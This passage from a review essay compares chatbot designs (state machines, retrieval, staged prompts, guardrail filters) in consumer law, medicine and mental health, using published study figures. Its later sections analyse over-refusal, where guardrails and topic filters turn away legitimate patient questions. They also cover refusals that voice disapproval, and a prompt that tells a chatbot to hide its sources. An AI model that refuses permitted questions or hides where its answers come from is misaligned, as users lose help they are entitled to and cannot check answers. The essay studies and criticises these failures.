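Fixed text is the best at preventing invented advice, but free generation has the best chance of catching an error in the dialogue flow, because the model can read what the patient wrote and respond to something the designer left out. A clinic that moves from free generation to fixed text may therefore give less invented advice but more bad advice caused by errors in the flow.

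### Five chatbots for consumer complaints

The most direct measurements come from *Grahak-Nyay* (Ganatra, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2025), which describes a chatbot of the same name that helps people in India with consumer complaints. The chatbot uses Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and 942 question-and-answer pairs on consumer law. For each message, the model rewrites the user's words as a standalone question, software fetches the four closest pairs, and the model answers from these and the chat history.

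Grahak-Nyay is a prompt-only agent with retrieval, because only its prompt sets the order of the conversation. The prompt tells the model to ask one question at a time about the cause, the other party and the outcome the user wants, and then to suggest a remedy. It also tells the model not to reveal that it used documents, which doesn't help users who want to check an answer. GPT-4o-mini rated 65 Grahak-Nyay conversations at 4.65 out of 5 for helpfulness but 3.61 for accuracy.

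*HalluDetect* (Anaokar, Ganatra and colleagues, 2025) compared this design with four others, using the same model and knowledge base for each. Another language model played the users, working from summaries of 30 earlier conversations between legal experts and the chatbot.

| Design | What it adds to retrieval | Flagged statements per turn | Conversations with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | Nothing | 0.82 | 60% |
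| Prompt-engineered | Instructions to stay within the documents | 0.77 | 63% |
| FactChecker | Separate checks on each claim | 0.59 | 50% |
| EditorBot | A model call that corrects the draft | 0.45 | 57% |
| AgentBot | Routing among specialist roles | 0.42 | 47% |

AgentBot had about half as many flagged statements per turn as the vanilla design. The percentages in the last column are consistent with 30 conversations per design, which would make the difference between these two 14 conversations against 18. AgentBot had about one fewer flagged statement per 32 turns than EditorBot, which has no roles. Anaokar and colleagues conclude that every design beat the vanilla one, but when they averaged the rate over conversations, the prompt-engineered chatbot did worse than vanilla, with 0.89 flagged statements per turn against 0.79.

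A language model also counted the hallucinations. The detector, HalluDetect, fetched twice as many documents as the chatbot had used and listed the chatbot's statements that contradicted them or lacked support. It then scored each statement from 1 to 5 for severity and kept those scoring 4 or 5. When people checked its flags on 115 conversations with the vanilla chatbot, only about 55% were correct. It found 81% of the real hallucinations when running on Llama 3.1 and 94% on GPT-4o-mini.

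These figures allow a rough correction:

true rate ≈ flagged rate × precision ÷ recall

Precision is the share of flags that were correct, and recall is the share of real hallucinations found. With the Llama figures, the vanilla chatbot's rate falls from 0.82 to about 0.55 per turn, and AgentBot's from 0.42 to about 0.28. AgentBot's rate stays lower as long as the detector makes the same kinds of mistakes on both. That assumption may not hold, because the detector had trouble distinguishing invented details from ones the user had supplied, and in one case flagged an email address the user had typed.

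The detector's prompt also excludes some hallucinated advice, namely plausible remedies that are missing from the documents but don't contradict them. The detector therefore counts mostly invented details such as addresses, phone numbers and laws, along with contradictions. It doesn't check for misrouted or premature advice, although AgentBot's roles seem well suited to preventing premature advice.

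In AgentBot, a model call named the receptionist reads each message and returns one word: paralegal, lawyer or drafter. The paralegal gathers information and may not give legal advice. The lawyer gives advice and asks no questions. The drafter writes notices and complaints. The receptionist should choose the paralegal until the user has explained the case.

This resembles a three-state script, but the paper describes no code that records which role spoke last or limits which may come next. The receptionist could choose the lawyer on the first turn, before anyone has asked what happened, and the paralegal's ban on advice is only an instruction. AgentBot therefore has routing but no finite-state dialogue manager, and it barely counts as a scaffold because the code runs whichever role the model picks. Its result suggests that dividing up the work may help, but it doesn't measure the effect of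 enforcing an order. The roles also have their own prompts, which may account for some of the difference.

### A state machine behind each answer

*Hallucination-Resistant, Domain-Specific Research Assistant with Self-Evaluation and Vector-Grounded Retrieval* (Bhavsar, Ereifej and Gurusami, 2025) describes RA-FSM, a system built at the technology company Coherent to answer research questions about photonics, the use of light in devices. RA-FSM has real states, but they control how it prepares a single answer.

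One model first decides whether the question is relevant, and code ends the process if it isn't. A second model scores its ability to answer as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The system answers if the score is at least 0.75. Otherwise, it splits the question into two or three parts, scores each, searches for what is missing and tries again, up to five times. If its confidence is still too low, it tells the user. Code also removes citations to documents the system didn't retrieve in that session.

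On 60 questions, 85% of RA-FSM's answers matched the meaning of a reference answer, compared with 77% for a single call to a GPT model. 3% contradicted the reference, compared with 20% for the single call. At a confidence threshold of 0.5, RA-FSM would answer 71.7% of the questions and abstain on the rest.

Bhavsar and colleagues credit much of the gain to the confidence check, partly because it withholds uncertain answers. Their percentages suggest that withholding answers contributed little. The percentages are consistent with 51 correct answers and 2 contradictions across all 60 questions, and with 38 correct answers and 1 contradiction among the 43 that passed the threshold. If those counts are right, withholding the other 17 answers would prevent one contradiction and lose 13 correct answers.

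Most of the improvement must come from elsewhere, and retrieval is the obvious candidate. The plain GPT call had no documents, and its input averaged 313 tokens, compared with 9,304 for RA-FSM. The comparison can't separate the effect of the states from that of the documents, or from that of the extra model calls that made RA-FSM take 55 seconds per question instead of 16. Experts who scored six of the questions gave both systems 4.3 out of 5 for correctness, but rated RA-FSM higher for evidence (4.2 to 1.3) and lower for clarity.

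RA-FSM's design is also limited for clinical use because it gets missing information from a search engine. Search results won't include a patient's temperature, so a medical version would need states that ask the patient questions.

### Adding states and changing nothing else

To isolate the effect of dialogue states, researchers would have to run the same model on the same documents with and without the states, and count false statements to users. Very few studies come close, and none described here does all of this. HalluDetect keeps the model and documents constant but adds no enforced states. RA-FSM adds states and documents together. JourneyBench penalises agents for inventing tool parameters but not for telling customers something false.

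Lee and colleagues added state machines to an otherwise identical system, with the same fine-tuned model and hospital materials. But they asked nurses which replies they preferred and did not count false statements. A nurse may prefer a reply because it asks a sensible question, whether or not the other reply contains an error.

Dokme and Heck (2026), in *Lost with a Map*, held the models constant and measured something close to misrouting. They studied what happens inside eight open models when a user changes a detail, such as the area for a hotel search. The old value kept influencing the model's next action. Four turns after the change, four of the eight models depended more on the original mention than on the correction.

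Dokme and Heck then added a controller that uses the model's internal activity to identify which details are relevant and corrects the database query before it runs. Across five models, the share of exactly correct queries rose from 32% to 62%, and task success from 27% to 37%. A wrong query can lead the model to accurately describe a hotel in the wrong part of town, so fewer wrong queries should mean less misrouted advice. However, they didn't count false statements to users, and the controller doesn't restrict what the model says about the results.

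## Tests of staged chatbots in medicine

The catheter study by Lee and colleagues comes closest to isolating what dialogue states add, because it has three versions of a chatbot, each built by adding one component to the last. The patients have cancer and a PICC, a thin tube that runs from a vein in the arm to a large vein near the heart. They look after the tube at home between rounds of chemotherapy. The first version is GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned (trained further) on 50 sample consultations. The second adds retrieval from patient education materials at Samsung Medical Center in Seoul. The third adds 30 finite-state machines.

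### Thirty small state machines

Two oncology nurses wrote the consultations as yes/no trees, which became state machines for problems such as bleeding, a torn catheter or a fever after flushing the catheter. Together the machines have 130 states and 72 conditional transitions, where the next state depends on the patient's answer. The largest machine, for bleeding, has seven states, and the one for a torn catheter has three states and no branches, so every patient with a torn catheter gets the same instructions in the same order.

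When a patient asks a question, the fine-tuned model picks the machine that fits best and gives a confidence score. If the score is at least 0.8, code starts that machine. Otherwise, the retrieval system answers. The model writes the score itself, so 0.8 doesn't necessarily mean it is right 80% of the time.

Inside a state machine, the system classifies each reply as yes or no, using keywords for simple replies and the language model for the rest. If the model classifies a reply as unclear, the code exits the state machine and passes the message to the retrieval system. A patient who told the fever machine "I don't have a thermometer but I can't stop shivering" would therefore probably not see the same question again. But they would also leave the fever check, and the answer they received would come from whatever the software found in the education materials.

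### What the nurses preferred

Three nurses, each with at least ten years' experience in this field, read all three versions' answers to 43 questions. For each question, they chose the most appropriate answer without knowing which version had produced it. The version with state machines won a majority on 34 questions (79.1%), the simpler versions won six, and three questions had no winner. All three nurses agreed on 23 questions, and on 20 of those they chose the answer from the version with state machines.

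Each nurse then rated each version from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. The state machines scored highest on most of them, including giving patients instructions they could act on (4.67). But they scored 3.33 for efficiency, compared with 4.00 for the fine-tuned model alone. With only three nurses, this gap is equivalent to two of them giving a 3 instead of a 4.

In a group interview, one nurse complained of "so many back-and-forths" that ended with contact details. Another noticed that when a patient answered "No" to a question about a symptom, the chatbot went straight to a message telling them to contact the hospital. Patients might see little reason to use the chatbot instead of phoning. The trees probably caused this, since a yes/no tree needs a useful answer at the end of both branches. Lee and colleagues suggest letting the model pick out several facts from one reply and skip questions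 the patient has already answered, which is essentially slot filling.

The study is decent evidence that experienced nurses prefer a chatbot that asks questions before it advises. It is much weaker evidence about safety, because the nurses' preferences don't show how often a chatbot says something false. Lee and colleagues concede that the blinding may have been "severely compromised", because the state machines produced noticeably longer answers with several turns. At least one of the nurses had used a rule-based chatbot before and may have recognised the format.

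The retrieval version was also unusually weak. It scored only 1.67 for accuracy, and its overall rating was lower than that of the model with no documents. The education materials were brief, and the software always fetched three passages, however poorly they matched the question. This undermined a safety feature that was supposed to make the chatbot recommend a clinic visit when it found nothing relevant.

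The state machines beat the fine-tuned model on its own, so the weak retrieval doesn't explain the whole result. But the version with state machines falls back on the same retrieval system when it can't classify a patient's reply, so those patients get their answers from the part of the system that the nurses rated worst.

The test probably rarely triggered this fallback. Lee and colleagues took their 43 questions from an earlier rule-based PICC chatbot. The questions originally came from real patients, but a script's designers had already planned for them. Lee and colleagues leave it to future work to measure how often the system uses its fallback.

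People stray from the expected format even when the task is simple. *SmartState* (Armstrong, Klusty and colleagues) describes a state machine that records when participants in a diet trial start and stop eating. Participants only had to text "startcal" or "endcal" with a time, but the system could not interpret 858 messages. The most common problem was a time like "startcal7", which could mean morning or evening. The paper gives an error rate of 3.5%, but that is a share of 24,403 messages, which include those the system sent. Participants sent 13,255, so the error rate for their messages was about 6.5%.

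### Routing patients to specialists

*CLARITY* (Shaposhnikov, Nesterov and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot that has had far more users. It runs on a Russian telehealth platform, where it asks about symptoms, suggests possible diagnoses and recommends a specialist. Its state machine has six states: greeting, collecting information, diagnosis and routing, moderation, emergency, and free dialogue for anything else. GigaChat, a Russian language model, writes most of the text.

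CLARITY's formal definition of δ, the function that picks the next state, adds a default state for input that nobody listed:

δ(q, w) = the target state of a transition whose conditions all hold

δ(q, w) = the default state, if there is no such transition

Here q is the current state, and w is the patient's message together with the conversation so far. Each state also has a function that produces the reply. The machine can pass through several states, up to a fixed limit, before it replies, so one message could finish the information gathering and lead to a referral in the same turn.

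The default state ensures that every message leads to some state. But many of the transition conditions are statistical classifiers that estimate, for example, whether a conversation describes an emergency, so a doctor can read where each transition leads but can't tell exactly which messages will trigger it. The definition also doesn't specify which transition to take if two are possible, as might happen when a patient mentions both chest pain and a forbidden topic.

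The emergency classifier matters most for safety. On 682 chats labelled by doctors, 72% of its alarms were correct, but it caught only 49% of the emergencies. Clinical staff accepted this because catching more emergencies would have doubled the number of alarms, and every alarm goes to an on-call doctor and may bring an ambulance. All users also see a separate questionnaire about warning signs, which may catch some of the missed cases.

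In real use, CLARITY identified 7.4% of cases as urgent. Shaposhnikov and colleagues consider this reassuring because it matches statistics from emergency departments. But multiplying the flagged rate by precision and dividing by recall, as with HalluDetect, gives a different picture:

7.4% × 0.72 ÷ 0.49 ≈ 10.9%

In the test, about 11% of cases were urgent, and the classifier missed roughly half of them. At those rates, it would miss an urgent case in one conversation in 18. The emergency state gives patients good advice, to call an ambulance immediately, but they see it only if the classifier sends them to that state.

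In 360 role-played chats, CLARITY's first choice of specialist matched an expert's choice 77% of the time. The paper also reports 96% for the top three choices, but this measure counts a success whenever any of CLARITY's three choices is among the expert's three, so a successful list may still omit the expert's first choice.

In the first pilot, in late 2024, patients started 1,534 consultations, and 62% of these ended with a recommendation. The average consultation took 2 minutes and 13 seconds, which Shaposhnikov and colleagues present as an advantage over a general practitioner's six or seven minutes. However, 31% of users said that the chatbot had asked too few questions, and only 18.2% found the consultation fully useful. A second pilot had 55,856 dialogues, of which 54.7% led to a possible diagnosis and a referral.

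Another classifier determines when CLARITY has asked enough questions. If it ends the questioning too soon, the patient gets premature advice even though the state machine has run every step in order. Shaposhnikov and colleagues mention this as one possible cause of the complaints but had not yet investigated it. They also did not check whether the explanations given to patients were factually correct.

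### Taking a history without giving advice

One version of Google's AMIE, a language-model system for medical consultations, gives patients no individual advice until a physician approves it. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe its three-phase conversation in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*. AMIE first collects the patient's history. It then lists possible diagnoses and asks questions to distinguish between them. Finally, it summarises what it has heard, invites corrections and explains that a physician will review the case.

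Each phase has its own prompt. The model moves to the next phase when it determines that it has enough information or when it reaches a turn limit. This is a form of step-by-step prompting in which the model controls most of the changes between steps.

A second model call screens every reply for individual advice, which Vedadi and colleagues define as a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to the patient. If it finds any, it rewrites the reply, with up to three attempts per turn. Vedadi and colleagues argue that an instruction in the prompt is not enough, because worried patients may press for a diagnosis and a model trained to be helpful may give one. After the conversation, AMIE writes a clinical note and a draft message to the patient. The physician can edit both before approving the message, or arrange a follow-up consultation instead.

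The researchers tested AMIE with patient actors in 60 scenarios. Two groups of clinicians took part in the same scenarios and, like AMIE, were barred from giving advice.

| Measure | AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations with no individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Invented or misremembered details in notes | 12.5% | 14.3% | 21% |

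AMIE withheld advice about as reliably as the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The physicians scored lower, but this is weak evidence about their ability, since they normally give advice and had no training for this task. Only one rater judged each consultation, and it is hard to decide what counts as advice. When three raters labelled earlier AMIE conversations, they agreed on 80% of turns. The test had no version of AMIE without the second model call, so it didn't measure how much that call contributed.

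This design still produces invented facts, but many of them appear in a note that a physician reads first. In one case, AMIE's note left out the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore rated gallbladder inflammation as less likely. Vedadi and colleagues found that the overseeing physicians could consistently correct such errors. But independent physicians who compared the diagnoses before and after editing found that the edits improved them in only 6.7% of scenarios and made them worse in 21.7%.

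Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, then tried AMIE with real patients. A hundred people at a primary care clinic in Boston chatted with it before an urgent-care appointment. This version has five phases and does present possible diagnoses to patients, as things to discuss with their doctor. A physician watched each conversation live and had instructions to stop it if there was a risk of harm.

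The physicians did not have to stop any of the 100 conversations, a result compatible with a true stopping rate of up to about 3%. They stepped in with a comment three times. Once they asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, and once they clarified when the patient should seek emergency care. The third time, they corrected AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come. The first two comments suggest that AMIE had left out a question or a warning that the physician considered important.

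The supervising physicians had instructions to correct any hallucinations they noticed, so one factual correction in 100 conversations is encouraging, but it is not a full count of hallucinations because they were mainly watching for danger in real time. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 88 of 98 cases and ranked it first in 55. Clinic staff had already screened out emergencies, and the study excluded pregnancy and mental health complaints, so it did not test AMIE on many of the patients for whom a mistake would be most dangerous.

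Neither AMIE study compares the phases with a single, simpler prompt. Thawinwisan, Liu and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *Evaluation of Prompt Design and Internal Reasoning in Chatbot-Based Medical History Taking*, although their stages existed only in the prompt. They used Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, and 66 simulated cases. Physicians checked how much of the relevant history each chatbot had asked about. A commercial rule-based symptom checker covered 51.1%, and the model with a minimal prompt covered 54.0%. A detailed prompt that set out the stages of a medical interview raised coverage to 59.8%, and to 72.3% when the model also reasoned before each question.

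Coverage differed widely between topics, which the overall scores don't show. The detailed prompt put past illnesses and family history near the end of the interview. Without reasoning, the model covered 36.0% of the items on past illnesses and only 7.1% of those on family history, apparently because it kept asking about the current complaint until it ran out of turns. With reasoning, it covered 93.0% and 98.2%. The symptom checker covered 94.7% of the items on past illnesses but only 3.6% of those on family history. Because the symptom checker was designed for a different purpose, its overall score is not a fair measure of what a script can do.

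### Scripted and generative chatbots for mental health

Scripted chatbots have a longer record in mental health than those built on language models. The meta-analysis *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots in Alleviating Symptoms* found that rule-based chatbots modestly reduced depressive symptoms, but it had too little data for a firm conclusion about language-model chatbots. In a later three-week trial, *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, both a structured generative chatbot and ChatGPT reduced depressive symptoms compared with no intervention, so structured therapy was not necessary for a short-term benefit. But average symptom scores can't show whether some users received harmful replies, since Tessa's script also helped on average even though it praised some users for dangerous answers.

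Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and User Experience*, report a more direct comparison. They randomly assigned 160 adults to a rule-based version of the therapy chatbot Woebot or a version with generated replies. Both had the same features, including an exercise for challenging negative thoughts. In the generative version, classifiers checked each user message for signs of danger and for irrelevant content before it reached the model, and code checked the model's reply before the user saw it.

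After two weeks, the groups were about equally satisfied and felt a similar bond with the chatbot. The clearest difference was in how often users said, when Woebot asked, that it had summarised their problem correctly. Users of the generative version said yes 98% of the time, compared with 69% for the rule-based version. About two-thirds of the generative group guessed correctly which version they had, but only a third of the rule-based group did, as one would expect if most people in both groups thought they were using the generative version.

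The researchers also reviewed all 2,207 generated replies and found none that gave medical advice or a diagnosis, used offensive language or answered an off-topic question. They conclude that no safety-related hallucination occurred, but they checked only for those four problems, not for unsupported statements in general. When one user said only that they felt "hungover", Woebot replied that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories". The reviewers called this undesired behaviour but not a failure. A mental health chatbot shouldn't assume that a user enjoyed drinking heavily.

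All the researchers worked for Woebot's maker, and the trial was too small to show whether the two versions differed. The language model was several generations old, so the trial is better evidence about this arrangement of checks than about how current models would behave.

Sun, de Wit and colleagues (2024), in *Script-Strategy Aligned Generation*, tried to keep a chatbot to a therapist's script while letting a language model write its replies. Fifteen people with psychology degrees wrote more than 1,800 lines of dialogue to encourage physical activity. The researchers then built four chatbots, and 43 people tried all of them.

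| Chatbot | Scripted questions asked | Empathy (1–5) | Motivation to change (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 98.81% | 2.53 | 2.86 |
| GPT-4o, topic only | 12.62% | 2.99 | 3.00 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned on the script | 70.24% | 2.94 | 3.00 |
| GPT-4o, guided through the script | 96.42% | 3.07 | 3.42 |

The researchers gave the GPT-4o version behind the 12.62% figure only a topic and a short description, so the figure doesn't show that GPT-4o ignored the script. The comparison between the last two versions is more informative. Guiding the model through the script got the questions asked much more reliably than fine-tuning on it. Sun and colleagues call the last version prompting, but at each turn the model received only the next moves that the script allowed, which makes it similar to the step-by-step scaffolds in customer service.

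GPT-4o without the script achieved most of the gain in empathy over the rule-based chatbot but only a quarter of the gain in motivation. Generated language alone may be enough to make a chatbot seem more understanding, but the therapists' questions may do more to help people change. However, the figures are based on participants' impressions after short conversations, and the study did not measure whether participants became more active.

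A second study, with 21 people over ten days, tested a looser version in which experts wrote only the topics, the main questions and some advice. This version required less than 40% of the scripted material, and Sun and colleagues report that it was about as effective as the full script. With so few people, the study could easily have missed an important difference.

Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression*, put a whole therapy session into one prompt. They started from a rule-based chatbot that helps young people with depression plan enjoyable activities. In early tests, the model followed the protocol less closely when given more freedom, so they told it to go through seven phases in a fixed order. It then completed all seven in each of 48 sessions with simulated users.

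Psychotherapists and advanced trainees rated the messages 5.90 out of 6 for safety, but gave the therapy itself an average of 4.03. The chatbot followed the steps well but was weaker at judging whether a proposed activity would suit or help the person. On a scale from 0 to 6, the raters gave the simulated users 1.23 for difficulty and 2.75 for authenticity. They noted that these users were especially cooperative when the chatbot asked them to think of positive activities, which a person with depression may find very hard to do.

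## When a guardrail turns away a legitimate question

Message checks like those in Woebot's generative version help keep a chatbot within its field, but they can also cause over-refusal, where the chatbot turns away people whose questions are within that field.

### Rules written as dialogue flows

NeMo Guardrails is an open-source toolkit from the chip company NVIDIA that sits between the user and the language model. Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues (2023), in *NeMo Guardrails*, describe how it handles each message in three stages:

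1. The language model restates the message as a canonical form, a short phrase that gives its meaning. For example, "How much did the nonfarm payroll rise by?" becomes "ask about headline numbers". Software adds the developer's most similar examples to the prompt as a guide.
2. Code looks for a dialogue flow that matches the canonical form and takes the next step from it. If no flow matches, the model chooses the next step.
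3. The model writes a reply that carries out the step.

To keep a chatbot out of politics, a developer writes a flow in which a political question leads to the step "inform cannot answer". The model then declines in its own words.

Canonical forms resemble intents, but an intent classifier has to pick from a closed list, whereas the model can write a form that nobody listed. Suppose a travel company has a flow for booking bus tickets and a customer asks for a flight. Rebedea and colleagues expect the model to produce a similar flow by itself. This makes the system less brittle, but the developer's rules no longer determine what happens next. The model may also word a listed form differently, so that the code fails to find the flow meant for it.

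The researchers tested this on 231 banking messages, three for each of 77 intents. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the expected form for only 38% of them. When the code accepted forms with a similar meaning, the figure rose to 73%, so more than half of the misses were differences in wording. But looser matching could turn away a legitimate question that merely resembles a blocked one.

The toolkit can also block harmful content. One extra model call checks the user's message and another checks the reply, each with a yes/no question. Rebedea and colleagues tested these checks on 100 harmful prompts and 100 helpful ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo blocked 93% of the harmful prompts on its own and close to 99% with both checks. The checks also blocked 2% of the helpful prompts with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 5% with an older model, text-davinci-003. Neither model refused any of the helpful prompts on its own, so the guardrails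 caused all the wrongful refusals.

For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the checks stopped about six more harmful prompts and two helpful ones. That is a good trade when half of all messages are harmful, but few real services get that mix. If 1% of messages were harmful, the checks would stop about six more harmful messages in every 10,000, along with 198 legitimate ones, or 33 wrongful refusals for each extra harmful message stopped. The 2% rate of wrongful refusals is uncertain, because two refusals in 100 are compatible with a true rate from well under 1% to about 7%.

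### What the toolkit does now

Those models are long out of date, and the toolkit has changed too. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* list 0.24.1 as the current version. According to NVIDIA's *Engine Feature Support*, the toolkit now has two engines. The older one still runs dialogue flows, while the newer one is faster but only checks messages, answers and tool calls. The recommended setup uses the faster engine whenever the developer's configuration allows it, so developers who write dialogue flows give up some speed.

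NVIDIA's *Restrict Topics with Llama 3.1 NemoGuard 8B TopicControl NIM* shows how developers can keep a chatbot on its subject with a ready-made topic filter. A small language model reads the developer's guidelines and labels the user's message "on-topic" or "off-topic". If the label is "off-topic", the main model never answers the message, and the user sees "I'm sorry, I can't respond to that."

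The sample guidelines include the instruction to "politely redirect the conversation", but the filter can only output a label, so this instruction can't affect the reply. In the newer engine, the refusal is a constant in the code, as NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.guardrails.iorails* shows. The 2023 design was more flexible because the model worded the refusal to suit the question.

The filter, NVIDIA's *llama-3.1-nemoguard-8b-topic-control*, also brings back a weakness of single-label classifiers. According to its model card, a message is off-topic if it violates at least one rule. Suppose a catheter patient writes, "My temperature is 38.5 and the dog has chewed my drainage bag. Will he get ill?" If the clinic's rules exclude questions about pets, the filter could block the whole message, including the patient's temperature.

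NVIDIA tested the filter on banking conversations in which 11% of the user's turns were off-topic, so a filter that never flagged anything would be 89% accurate. The card gives no false-alarm rate, and the only risk it lists is that a chatbot may engage with off-topic content.

### How false alarms add up

Suppose the clinic receives 1,000 messages, of which 50 are off-topic. Its filter catches 95% of the off-topic messages and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

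off-topic messages refused = 50 × 0.95 = 47.5

legitimate messages refused = 950 × 0.05 = 47.5

The filter is right 95% of the time on both legitimate messages and those it should refuse, but legitimate messages are 19 times as common, so half of all refusals are mistakes.

People usually send more than one message, so the share of conversations with a mistake is higher than the share of messages. If the filter wrongly flags a fraction f of legitimate messages, and the errors are independent, then over n turns:

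P(at least one wrongful refusal) = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

The table shows the results for three false-alarm rates, with the filter still catching 95% of off-topic messages.

| Legitimate messages wrongly flagged | Share of refusals that are mistakes | Legitimate ten-turn conversations with at least one wrongful refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 40% |
| 2% | 29% | 18% |
| 1% | 17% | 10% |

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A patient with an unusual problem or writing style may trigger the filter repeatedly. In the extreme case, 5% of patients would have every message refused and nobody else would have any refused. The true share of affected conversations would be between 5% and 40%, but a lower share would mean that the same people were being refused repeatedly.

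### Measured rates

A false-alarm rate of 5% is realistic for difficult messages. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) describes a new guardrail that wrongly flagged 4% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a collection of alarming-sounding questions such as "How can I not bomb the test at school?" Patients' questions may trigger similar errors. For example, a filter for sexual content might block a patient from asking whether it is safe to have sex with a catheter in place, which is an ordinary question for a catheter nurse.

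A filter outside the model can block more prompts than the model itself refuses. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that on OR-Bench-Hard, another test of over-refusal, the provider's classifier blocked 17.4% of the prompts sent to Claude Opus 5, and the model refused another 6.2%. Nearly three-quarters of the refusals came from the classifier, and a clinic could not remove those by rewriting its prompt. Both tests use prompts chosen to cause false alarms, so ordinary users should see far fewer.

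These tests cover filters for harmful content, and there is less evidence on how often topic filters turn away legitimate requests. Developers still have a reason to use topic filters, because *OffTopicEval* (2025) found that even the strongest models it tested were unreliable at accepting requests within their assigned role and refusing those outside it. Short prompt additions that pointed the model back to the question or its instructions substantially improved its refusals, so a developer could try those before adding a filter.

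Dhavalikar and Vijayan (2025), in *Utilizing Large Language Models for Focused Conversational Assistants*, report both kinds of mistake in a bank's assistant that had only a prompt to keep it in scope. It answered a question about how banking had changed since Covid, which the bank considered out of scope. It also frequently classified requests as out of scope when it should have acted on them. They don't say how often either mistake happened.

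They solved this by going back to a closed list. A classifier assigns each message to one of 19 intents, and messages assigned to the out-of-scope intent get a fixed reply. On test messages, the classifier scored above 99% on a measure that penalises both missed and wrongly flagged messages. But one of their examples of an out-of-scope message, "Which is the best car?", is easy to recognise.

A customer who wants to close an account would be a harder case, because none of the 19 intents covers this. The classifier would have to choose the wrong intent or turn the customer away, even though this is clearly a legitimate request to make of a bank. Five people rated the new assistant's answers, but all 40 questions belonged to intents that it was designed to answer, so the ratings don't show how people felt about its refusals.

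### Verdicts that change with the documents

A guardrail may also treat the same question differently on different occasions. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether guardrails change their verdicts when they see retrieved documents along with the user's message. The study added five harmless Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful requests and tested five guardrail models. The guardrails changed their verdicts on the requests in 10.9% of cases on average, although the passages should have made no difference. When the guardrails judged answers instead, they changed 8.4% of their verdicts.

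Most of these passages were related to the request, but randomly chosen ones also changed verdicts. A single passage was enough to cause many of the changes. Asking one model to reason harder reduced the changes only slightly, as did telling the guardrails to ignore the documents.

The more relevant test for over-refusal used 1,569 safe requests that resembled unsafe ones. Adding documents changed about 14% of the guardrails' verdicts on these requests. On average, a third of the changes were for the worse, so roughly one safe request in 20 was blocked only when the documents were included. About twice as many verdicts changed in the other direction, so false alarms fell overall. She and colleagues suggest that guardrails may associate encyclopedic text with safety, which would also explain why most changes on harmful requests let something harmful through.

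Whether a clinic's chatbot answers a patient could therefore depend partly on which leaflet pages the software happened to fetch. The developer can avoid this by having the guardrail check the message before retrieval. The guardrail may still need the earlier conversation, because a message like "38.5" or "is that normal?" has no obvious topic by itself.

### How people react to a refusal

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, studied how people react to different kinds of refusal. Each of 480 Americans read eight questions, imagined having a given motive for asking each one, and rated a prewritten reply on qualities such as helpfulness and frustration. The table applies the study's four kinds of refusal to the catheter patient's question about taking a bath, with illustrative wording.

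| Kind of refusal | Example | How participants received it |
|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | "I can't answer that." | Worst |
| Redirection | "I can't advise on baths, but I can tell you about changing the bag." | Better than a flat refusal |
| Refusal with a reason | "I can't advise on baths because I only check for fever." | Slightly better than redirection |
| Partial help | "Keeping clean is an important part of living with a catheter." | Best of the four |

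Partial help hurt users' impressions less than half as much as a flat refusal. All four kinds of refusal still scored worse than a full answer, even when participants imagined a harmful motive. The ratings can therefore help a developer choose a kind of refusal, but not decide which requests to refuse.

Partial help, which Zheng and colleagues define as giving a deliberately vague reply without saying that anything is being withheld, also has a drawback in medicine. A patient could mistake the reply about keeping clean for permission to take a bath. A safer reply would give the general information and add that the chatbot can't say whether a bath is all right, but the study didn't test one. The study also covered sensitive topics such as offensive language and privacy, not questions outside a chatbot's field, and each exchange ended after one reply.

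Current models seldom refuse as curtly as NVIDIA's filter, whose stock sentence contains an apology but no reason or alternative. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models. Of the refusals, 23% gave no reason, 55% offered help with something else and 39% provided some other help. Apologies appeared in more than 90% of refusals from early 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic models, but in at most 4% of refusals from the companies' early 2026 models.

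Giving a reason for a refusal can also cause problems. Li and colleagues found that the reason given was usually that the request was wrong or harmful. Even when the request concerned suicide or self-harm, about 40% of refusals expressed disapproval of it. The researchers didn't measure how users reacted, but a distressed person could easily take this as blame, and someone refused by mistake would have even more reason to resent it.

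### Compared with "I didn't understand"

Older systems often apologised for not understanding, which callers reasonably found tiresome, but callers could tell from the message that the system had misunderstood their words, so it made sense to try again. "I'm sorry, I can't respond to that" suggests that the subject itself is forbidden. If the filter has made a mistake, different wording might well get through, but the patient has no reason to try it.

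The newer reply reads more smoothly and the old loop may be gone, but the patient still gets no answer, as happened to the Tessa user who asked about privacy. Transcripts like Tessa's are scarce for services with modern topic filters, perhaps partly because people who get such a reply leave.

The developer may also find the problem harder to notice. Old systems logged a failure when they didn't understand a message, but a filter that turns away a legitimate question logs a blocked message, just as it does when it blocks correctly. Somebody has to read a sample of the blocked messages to find the mistakes. At the clinic in the example, this would mean reading 95 messages for every 1,000 received, about half of them blocked by mistake.

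### Remedies and their costs

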